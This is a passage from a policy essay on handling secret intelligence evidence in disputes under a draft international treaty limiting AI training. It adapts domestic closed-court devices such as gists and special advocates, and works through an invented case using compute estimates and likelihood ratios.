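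Evidence of a breach would come mainly from states' own intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at short notice. A technical body would collect this information. An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would decide whether a state had broken the agreement. The Council would act by consensus, and no rule requires an accused member to stand aside, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. It could also veto an inspection on its own territory.

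Under the draft, a dispute begins when one state notifies another of a "concern". The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accusing state can take it to the Council, which may ask the technical body to gather documents and hold "closed technical sessions". The draft does not specify what the notice must contain, who may attend the sessions or whether the accused state may see the evidence. It also does not provide for special advocates, gists or substitutions.

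The technical body would still have to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If an American agency gave it a report from a source inside a Chinese data centre, a literal reading of the draft would require the body to send the report to Beijing. The draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but does not explain how to reconcile the two duties. The agency would probably keep the report to itself. A smaller country accused by either power would have no stated right to see anything.

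A state with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may also act alone, as a last resort, by sabotage or military force. It must then publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it is targeting, at once or as soon as security permits. The draft does not require a complaint to be this specific.

Two earlier reports deal mainly with how to detect violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. One is national intelligence, which they consider "harder for third parties to verify". They do not try to design an institution, but they compare two kinds of inspector. An accused state would trust a neutral inspector more easily than one from a rival state, but a neutral inspector would lack the major powers' intelligence. Scher and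 Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, leave enforcement aside. They suggest that international inspectors interview AI researchers in a neutral setting, and that both sides check each other's claims in data centres they both trust.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests something closer to a court, in which one method of gathering evidence would require approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. But approving a search for evidence is a smaller task than deciding whether a state has broken an agreement. The main evidence of how the domestic devices would perform in that larger task is their record in court.

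### What courts have that rival states lack

Closed procedures need a judge who can read the secret file and whose ruling both sides will obey. States can, in principle, create such a tribunal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, encourages its members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. But the accusing state would choose which files the tribunal saw, and might not be free to show all of them. Scher and colleagues point out that agencies commonly share intelligence on condition that the recipient gets permission before passing it on, possibly even to an oversight body.

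The tribunal cannot force a state to disclose anything, but this matters less than it might seem because British and American judges cannot do so either. In AF's case, the Home Secretary gave up the control order rather than disclose the evidence. A tribunal could likewise let a state keep its secrets but refuse to rule in that state's favour.

In domestic cases, governments also have a legal duty to hand over exculpatory material, but intelligence agencies have no such duty in disputes between states. According to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear arms control treaties do not require these agencies to share information, and they do so only voluntarily and inconsistently. A treaty could create the duty, but no outsider could search the agencies' files to check compliance.

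Leaks are a crime in domestic systems. A special attorney in the US removal court faces at least ten years in prison for telling the client a secret. The draft AI treaty treats exposing a whistleblower as a violation of the agreement but states no penalty for the individual responsible. Governments could agree to prosecute tribunal staff who leak, and Scher and colleagues note that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already face criminal penalties. This would not deter an official of the accused state from passing a secret to their own government, because that government would welcome the leak.

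A special advocate must be someone the accuser will trust with its secrets and the accused will trust with its defence. This is difficult even within one country. In al-Libi's case, officials took files from the advocate's safe. The draft treaty's challenge inspections are a useful model, since the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors.

Finally, a government that refuses disclosure in a domestic court may lose a point in the case, a control order or a whole prosecution. An accusing state that refused would lose only the tribunal's finding, which could lead to sanctions or an order to give up AI hardware. The United States or China could still act without that finding, but a smaller state usually could not, so it would lose more by refusing.

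A treaty could give the major powers more reason to disclose some of their evidence. Members of the draft agreement promise not to retaliate against a state that takes measured protective action. They could limit that promise to states that first give the accused state a gist of the evidence and let a tribunal hear its reply. This condition would need an exception for emergencies, which states that wanted to act quickly would be tempted to overuse.

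### A minimum gist with a limit on detail

Without a gist, an accused state can only deny the allegation, and its rival will ignore the denial. Even a vague gist would be more useful to a state than it was to AF or Bank Mellat, because under the draft treaty each state would keep a register of its chip clusters, updated at least every 90 days. If the state were told only that a prohibited training run took place at one of three sites in the spring, it could collect the power records and computing logs for all three.

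The draft also makes the dispute more about facts than many security cases are, because it presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The accused state therefore gains little by explaining its motives. It has to show that the training run did not happen or stayed within the limits, and its records may prove either.

But the accused state writes those records itself, so they have the same problem as payment labels written by the bank that made the payments. Baker and colleagues describe a partial solution. The accused state hands over details of the computing work it claims to have done, and inspectors repeat random parts of it on machines that both sides have secured. If the results match, the claim is more believable. The method still needs technical work, and it cannot rule out a secret data centre elsewhere.

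Giving the accused state more detail would help it answer the accusation, but would also help it find the source. A state can do more than an individual to find and punish an informant, because it can search phone records, question staff and imprison them. It can also permanently cut off a technical source, for instance by replacing a compromised router.

As in domestic cases, the danger of a gist depends on how many people knew the detail behind it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A gist based on something that hundreds of engineers knew would endanger each of them only slightly. But Baker and colleagues also warn that a state breaking the rules might involve only a small group of vetted and closely watched people. A gist is therefore likely to be most dangerous when the violation is deliberate and well hidden.

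If the gist names a secret site where a prohibited training run is still under way, the accused state can start moving the chips out. British judges rarely had to consider this problem, because the people in the control order cases were answering allegations about things they had already done.

The minimum gist could work between states if it were changed to deal with these dangers. It should include the type of breach, a time period and a group of possible sites, which can include some the accuser does not suspect. If the allegation concerns a single hidden site, the accused state should learn the location only when an inspection begins. The draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to let inspectors in, and allows officials to watch the site and search vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

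### Dropping evidence that the accuser will not disclose

Sometimes even a vague gist would expose the source. The accusing state should then have to choose, as the Home Secretary had to in AF's case, between giving the gist and doing without the evidence. This rule could apply between states unchanged, because nobody needs a security clearance and the accusing state keeps control of its secret. Other countries would also have more reason to respect the tribunal's findings, because it could not rely on evidence the accused state had no chance to answer.

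The rule could let a real violation go unpunished. Scher and colleagues would find this hard to accept, because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. An accusing state that shared this belief would not withdraw its evidence and abandon the accusation.

An accuser that drops the evidence in the tribunal can still restrict exports, impose its own sanctions or warn its allies privately. It mainly loses the tribunal's help in persuading countries that do not already trust it. Those countries would have little reason to believe a finding based on evidence that only the accuser and a few judges had seen.

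The accuser's freedom to act alone also limits how much disclosure a tribunal can demand. If the judges insist on a detailed gist, the major powers will stop bringing cases and may turn to sabotage or air strikes sooner. If they demand nothing, the accused state has no reason to take part. A compromise is possible because the accused state knows its own data centres, so it can often answer a gist that would be too thin for an individual to answer. It therefore seems better to set a low minimum that nobody can waive, since the strongest states would ignore a high one.

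When an accuser withdraws its evidence, the tribunal should record the breach as "not established" rather than declare that the accused state complied, because it does not know that. If the remaining evidence raises suspicion, the tribunal can still take some of the steps that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings. These range from requesting clarification to shutting down computing clusters during an investigation, which would be expensive for an innocent state.

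### Replacing secret evidence or summarising it

A CIPA substitution usually replaces classified information that the defence wants to use. In a dispute between states, the secret would more often be part of the accuser's own case, as it was in the prosecution of Jeffrey Sterling.

The accusing state could sometimes replace secret evidence with evidence from another source. Suppose an engineer at a power company secretly reports that a warehouse is using as much electricity as a large data centre. The accusing state could look for satellite images of heat coming off the building. The accused state can examine the images and explain them, and nobody has to mention the engineer. This kind of substitution could work without changes, because the tribunal relies only on the images and does not have to compare them with the engineer's report.

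An accused state could protect its own secrets in a similar way. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which concerns domestic lawsuits, points out that one type of access can often substitute for another, so a company may not need to hand over a sensitive item. A state that refuses to hand over a model could instead let inspectors run an agreed test that reveals only whether the model passed.

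A written summary of secret intelligence is riskier, because an agency summarising a report on a rival would have at least as much reason to slant it as the prosecutors had in Pirouz Sedaghaty's case. A tribunal should accept a summary only if someone independent has compared it with the original. If the accuser will not allow that, the accuser should find other evidence or drop the point.

### A narrow duty to disclose exculpatory material

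Replacement evidence can also mislead. The engineer's report might add that the warehouse's owner mines cryptocurrency, which would explain the heat. An accuser that produces the images but leaves out the mining is hiding exculpatory material.

In one respect this duty matters less between states than in court, because an accused state already has much of the evidence that could clear it, such as computing logs and delivery records for chips. But it lacks evidence about the source. Only the accuser knows whether the engineer has invented stories before, or whether its own analysts disagreed about what the report meant.

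A general duty to search every intelligence file for material that helps the other side would not work, because no tribunal could enforce it. Even under a federal court's supervision, the prosecutors in *Moussaoui* made one important disclosure late, and a rival state's intelligence service would be under less pressure to comply.

The High Court's 2015 ruling on reviews in SIAC suggests a narrower duty. For each allegation, an accusing state could give the special advocate everything the writer of its intelligence report relied on. A senior official could also sign a statement that the agencies know of nothing else that seriously undermines the allegation, and the treaty could make a false statement a breach. This would catch some mistakes and discourage some lies. But the tribunal would rarely be able to prove that a statement was false, so it should not treat a signed statement as proof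 that the accuser has disclosed everything.

### Special advocates whom both states approve

Special advocates may be more useful in AI disputes than in many terrorism cases, because accusations about AI will often depend on the accuser's reasoning rather than on what one person did on a particular day. An agency might estimate from heat, electricity use and chip purchases that a site could have completed a prohibited training run. An advocate who understands data centres could show that the agency had misjudged how heavily the site used its chips.

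A special advocate in an AI dispute would need technical help. *Barriers to Evidence* lists expertise, computing power and infrastructure among the kinds of access that matter in AI cases, along with the more familiar access to models and documents. British special advocates have to ask permission to consult an expert, but in a dispute between states the advocate should have security-cleared experts from the start.

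Advocates would be less useful against a human source who was lying. If an engineer claims to have seen a secret cluster in a particular building, someone who works there could best contradict this, but the advocate cannot ask them without revealing the claim.

Neither state would accept the other's lawyer as a special advocate. They could, however, maintain a list of lawyers and engineers from other countries and require both sides to approve each appointment, as the draft treaty does for inspectors. The advocates' home countries would have to make leaks a crime. Even then, the accused state might bribe an advocate, threaten their family or break into their phone. The accuser may decide that no foreigner should see its best intelligence.

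Advocates could reduce this risk by agreeing to be physically isolated while a case lasts, which Baker and colleagues mention as a possibility for volunteers who inspect sensitive AI systems. Isolation would be unbearable in a British case that runs for years, but a dispute under the draft treaty might take only weeks. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states could jointly build an AI system to evaluate each other's models without leaking secrets. A similar system might examine secret intelligence, and its memory, unlike a person's, could be wiped afterwards. Each state would first have to believe that the other had not tampered with the system.

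With these changes, special advocates could test evidence, but only evidence that the accusing state is willing to show to a few neutral outsiders.

### Why cleared counsel would not work

Cleared counsel can keep talking to the client after reading the secret evidence. This would be valuable to an accused state, because its engineers could explain technical evidence to them in minutes.

But in a dispute between states, the client would be a rival government. Its lawyers may be its own officials, and its laws may require them to tell it what they know. The accusing state could hardly prosecute them for revealing the secret once they were home. Even a lawyer who wanted to keep the secret would have to discuss the case with officials trained to notice what the lawyer's questions reveal.

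Rival states should therefore not use cleared counsel for evidence that the accused state must not see. Close allies in a dispute with each other might be able to, since they already share intelligence and can punish a leak by sharing less.

### Layered hearings that protect both sides

Two states could copy the private part of the hearing in Apple's case almost unchanged. Much of what they would want to hide in an AI dispute, such as the layout of a data centre or a method for evading chip monitoring, is dangerous mainly if third countries or criminals learn it. The two states could therefore discuss it freely with each other in private.

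In a British case the government holds the secrets, but in a dispute between states the accused has secrets too, so the closed part of the hearing would have to protect both sides' evidence. The accused state's best defence may be a set of computing logs that would also reveal to its rival how it trains its models. The tribunal should be able to examine those logs without the accuser present, then give the accuser a gist of them. The accuser might learn only that the site's computing time was fully accounted for, so it would want its own special advocate to check the logs.

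Each state has a reason to care how well the procedure works, because each may have to answer the other's secret evidence. An accusing state that insists on gists with little detail and weak special advocates will have to accept the same when its rival produces secret logs.

The danger is that everything moves to the most secret level, because officials will usually prefer a closed session if one is available. The British government did so when it tried to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. The side asking for a closed session should have to explain, item by item, why the private part of the proceedings would not be enough. If the tribunal rejects the explanation, that side can disclose the item or withdraw it.

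### Secret evidence as a reason to inspect

A tribunal judging rival states should not find a breach on evidence it has heard ex parte. Even an intelligence report written in good faith can look stronger than it is when the opposing state cannot question it, and the judges would have few ways of checking it themselves. A mistaken finding could be very hard to reverse if it led to sanctions or an attack.

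Ex parte review is much better suited to deciding whether to inspect a site. The judges would need only a reasonable suspicion, and inspectors would soon find out whether it was right. Their findings, unlike the original tip, would be evidence that both states could see and argue about. The IAEA has worked this way. According to Scher and colleagues, it has benefited from member states' intelligence about undeclared enrichment in Iran, and intelligence also led it to require a special inspection in North Korea.

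The draft treaty would need to deny an accused member a vote on inspections, because its Council must approve them unanimously. Alternatively, an independent judge could approve inspections, much as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests for its own method of gathering evidence. If states had to consent to the judge when they joined the agreement, an accused state could not later insist on a friendlier judge.

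An accuser could abuse this by inventing suspicions to get inspectors into a rival's most sensitive laboratories. The draft limits the harm by capping inspections at 20 a year in each country and requiring inspectors to report only what concerns the agreement. The judge could also refuse further requests from a state whose earlier tips had turned up nothing.

The accused state might refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal as a breach in itself, or presume that the state has something to hide. Either rule seems fair if the state knows which site the inspectors want to see and what kind of violation they are looking for. The state could still leave the treaty, as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other governments could then judge its refusal without seeing the secret evidence.

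## A disputed training run taken through the procedure

This dispute is invented, including the states, evidence and probabilities. State A and state B have agreed not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Unlike the draft, their agreement does not put inspectors permanently in data centres. B has declared a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says it only runs existing models there for customers. A believes that B used all the chips throughout April to train a new model.

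A neutral tribunal hears the case. B must receive a minimum gist of any secret evidence A relies on, and a special advocate approved by both states reads the evidence itself.

### How far over the limit the run would be

Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips in a training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so A assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that they achieve 40% of their top speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

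10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 30 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about ten times the limit, which the chips would pass in just under three days.

B would gain little by disputing A's assumptions about speed, because a month of training at only 4% utilisation would still break the limit. B's useful defence is that the chips were not training a model at all. Running an existing model does not count towards the limit, however many operations it takes. But B should be careful about claiming that it was only giving an older model extra training, because the draft treaty sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for that, which these chips would reach in about seven hours.

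The argument would be different under other proposed agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals with limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. If the limit were 10²⁵, the case could depend on utilisation, because the same run would be legal at 38%. If the limit were 10²⁷, A would have no case.

### What A does with each item of evidence

A can show B its satellite readings of the site giving off heat at a high, steady rate throughout April. Several organisations already track data centres openly with satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A might reduce the resolution of its readings before sharing them, to hide how good its satellites are.

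The readings support A's claim that the chips were busy. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s produce about 10 megawatts of heat. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI uses a data centre's cooling equipment to estimate its electricity use, and then its computing power. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone leave a wide range of possible amounts of computation. Heat also does not show what the chips were computing. B could answer that customers kept the site busy, and ask them to confirm what it billed them.

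A also has a private test, on which B's latest model scored about as well as models trained with 10²⁵ operations. If A showed B the questions, B could train its next model on them, which would make the test useless. A therefore offers a substitution: B admits how capable the model is, which any user can see, and A keeps the questions secret.

This should leave B about as able to defend itself as seeing the questions would. The advocate's technical experts should therefore check the test for mistakes and for questions whose answers were already on the internet. A should also admit any result that helps B, such as a model trained within the limit scoring nearly as well.

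If B refuses to make the admission, neutral experts could run a fresh test on the model. Scher and Thiergart point out that the experts would have to make sure B had supplied the right model and that neither side could steal the other's secrets. They also note that the science of testing AI models is still at an early stage.

B can best answer the score by saying that it used better methods, not more computing. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over two years, a run at the limit could match an older run ten times its size. If A compared B's model with models from two years ago, the score is weak evidence. But the draft treaty also restricts research that would greatly reduce the computing needed, so B might be admitting to a different breach by giving this answer.

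A's third item is an intercepted message in which the site's manager tells a ministry that "the big run" will finish on Thursday. Even a vague gist would suggest to B that A can read the manager's messages, and B would change how it sends them. A withdraws the message, so B does not have to answer it. But A should not be able to withdraw a part that helps B. If the manager goes on to say that the big run is a weather forecast, A must concede that fact or drop the allegation.

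The last item comes from an engineer at the site, who told A that a single training job was using all the chips on one night in April. A decides to give B a gist of this report.

### How much the gist reveals about the informant

Twelve people worked at the site that night, and 400 worked there at some point between April and June. The table adds a middle option, which is to name only the month.

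| Period named in the gist | Staff who could be the informant | Chance of identifying the informant by a random guess | Computing time B has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night (12 hours) | 12 | 8% | 120,000 chip-hours |
| April | 150 | 0.7% | 7.2 million chip-hours |
| April to June | 400 | 0.25% | 21.8 million chip-hours |

If A names the night, B can look up what the chips were doing. It might find that engineers were running every chip at once to test the cooling system, and that the informant mistook this for training. But B would then have only 12 people to investigate in looking for the informant.

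If A names only the quarter, B has about 180 times as much computing time to check and no reason to pick out the cooling test. B could still use its logs to clear itself, but they would have to account for about 97% of the quarter, because at the speed A assumes, three days of unexplained computing would be enough for a breach. If A named only April, the logs would have to account for about 90% of the month.

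Naming April seems the best choice. B already knows from the heat readings that A is interested in that month, so naming it reveals less than it otherwise would. The gist could say that a single training job used all the chips at some time in April.

The engineer is in more danger than the table suggests, because B would not guess at random. B could check who had travelled abroad or who had access to the screens that show running jobs. If only 20 of the 150 had that access, a gist mentioning the screens would be nearly as dangerous as one naming the night. A should therefore leave out how the informant knew. A should also be careful about using the same informant in a later case, because B could compare the two staff lists.

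A could also rely on the draft treaty, which requires members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If A first got the engineer's family out of B, it could safely name the night, and the advocate could question the engineer. But A would lose its source at the site, and B might punish colleagues who had helped.

Even if the engineer is right, one night of training does not prove a breach. Twelve hours at the assumed speed comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, a sixth of the limit. A needs the heat readings to argue that the same job continued for the rest of the month.

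### What A loses by dropping evidence

The tribunal can use odds to estimate how much dropping an item of evidence would change its conclusion. It starts with the prior odds, which express its view of the case before considering the evidence. Here the prior odds that B broke the limit are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

Each item then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if B had broken the limit than if it had not. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing this much heat if B broke the limit, and a 30% chance if it did not. The ratio is 3. The test score has a ratio of 4 and the informant's report a ratio of 10. If the items are independent, the tribunal multiplies the prior odds by each ratio in turn:

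1/4 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 30

The odds of a breach are now 30 to 1, which is a probability of 30/31, or about 97%.

| Evidence the tribunal counts | Odds of a breach | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, test score and informant at 10 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| Heat, test score and informant at 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Heat and test score only | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The middle row is for an untested informant. A may have good reasons for its ratio of 10, but nobody on B's side has been able to challenge the report with facts from that night. A tribunal that lowers the ratio to 2 allows for the chance that such a challenge would have succeeded.

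Dropping the informant altogether raises the chance that B is innocent from about 3% to 25%. A still wins if the standard of proof is that a breach is more likely than not, but if the tribunal must be 90% sure, A wins only with the informant counted at 10.

How much A's case weakens when it drops one item also depends on what other evidence it has. If the intercepted message had a ratio of 5, it would raise the probability only from 97% to 99% if A also used the informant's evidence, but from 75% to 94% if it didn't. Withdrawing either the message or the informant would therefore weaken A's case much less than withdrawing both.

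B would probably attack the prior odds too. If the tribunal started from odds of 1 to 19, or 5%, the same evidence would give a probability of 86% with the informant and 39% without. The parties should argue about this starting point openly, because it does not depend on any secret.

### Where the ratios come from and when they mislead

Most of these ratios would be judgements, but experiments can sometimes supply one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the electricity use of data centres. Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the paper's method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

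This gives a likelihood ratio of 96. A single alarm would raise the probability of undeclared training in B's case from 20% to 96%, although it would not show how large the run was. But A would need a meter on the site's power supply, and the ratio applies only if the site resembles the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues warn that innocent work can have a similar rhythm, such as when a company runs a large batch of tests on a finished model. If such work caused false alarms 20% of the time, the ratio would fall to about 5.

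Multiplying ratios also assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once we know whether B broke the limit, seeing one item does not change the probability of seeing another. Kimpson and colleagues did not treat successive readings from the same run as independent, because the run's underlying rhythm and background activity stay the same. We therefore cannot multiply 96 by 96 for two alarms from one afternoon.

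A's evidence could have the same problem. Perhaps the engineer never saw the training job, but guessed it was running because the site was using so much power. The satellites detected the heat from that same power use, so counting both items would count one fact twice. If the heat readings add nothing to the engineer's report, the probability falls from 97% to 91%.

One innocent explanation can also account for two items of evidence. B might have spent April using an old model to write practice material for a small new one, which it then trained within the limit. This would both heat the building and improve the new model's test score. Once the tribunal knows about the heat, the score might deserve a ratio of only 1.5 instead of 4. Without the informant's evidence, the probability of a breach would then fall from 75% to 53%. The special advocate should therefore look for explanations that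 cover several items at once, because they can weaken A's case more than separate objections.

### When the advocate cannot question B's engineers

The advocate cannot ask B's engineers what the chips were doing on the night in the informant's report without revealing which night it was.

The advocate can instead ask about every night from April to June. A data centre's software can record every job, so B would hand over the full log, with a reason for each unusually heavy load. The advocate would then look up the relevant night in private. If the entry said "cooling test", the advocate could use it to challenge the informant without telling B why it mattered.

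A would object that B could have invented the entry. Inspectors could test the log by repeating some of its jobs in a data centre that both states trust. They would then work out whether the computing time left unexplained would be enough for a breach, a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

They would not need to repeat many jobs. To hide even the smallest breach in April, B would have to falsify about a tenth of the month's log. If the entries were of equal size, a random sample of 44 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one false entry. The advocate could add the informant's night to the sample, and B would not know which of the 45 entries it was.

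But Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check among the unsolved problems.

### When A will not search its own files

Evidence for the innocent explanation may also be in A's files. Another of A's agencies might know that B had ordered new cooling equipment for delivery in April, which would make a test a more likely explanation. A may refuse to search for such evidence, or search only where it expects to find none.

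B could make the search easier by openly listing the explanations it wants A to look for, such as a cooling test, a large batch of model tests or an unusually busy customer. B can write this list without seeing secret evidence, so the list reveals nothing about A's sources. A would search its files on this site for those explanations, and a senior official would sign a statement of the result.

If A refuses, the tribunal can give A's evidence less weight. It could presume that A is hiding files that would help B, just as it could presume that a state refusing an inspection has something to hide. It might count the informant's report at 2 instead of 10, or ignore it completely.

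A might accept this if 75% were enough to win. The tribunal could order an inspection before deciding whether B broke the agreement. Suppose B's logs would pass the inspectors' check 95% of the time if B were innocent and 5% of the time if it were guilty. Starting from 75%, a pass would reduce the probability of a breach to about 14%, and a failure would raise it to about 98%. A failed check would strengthen A's case slightly more than the informant would at the full ratio of 10.
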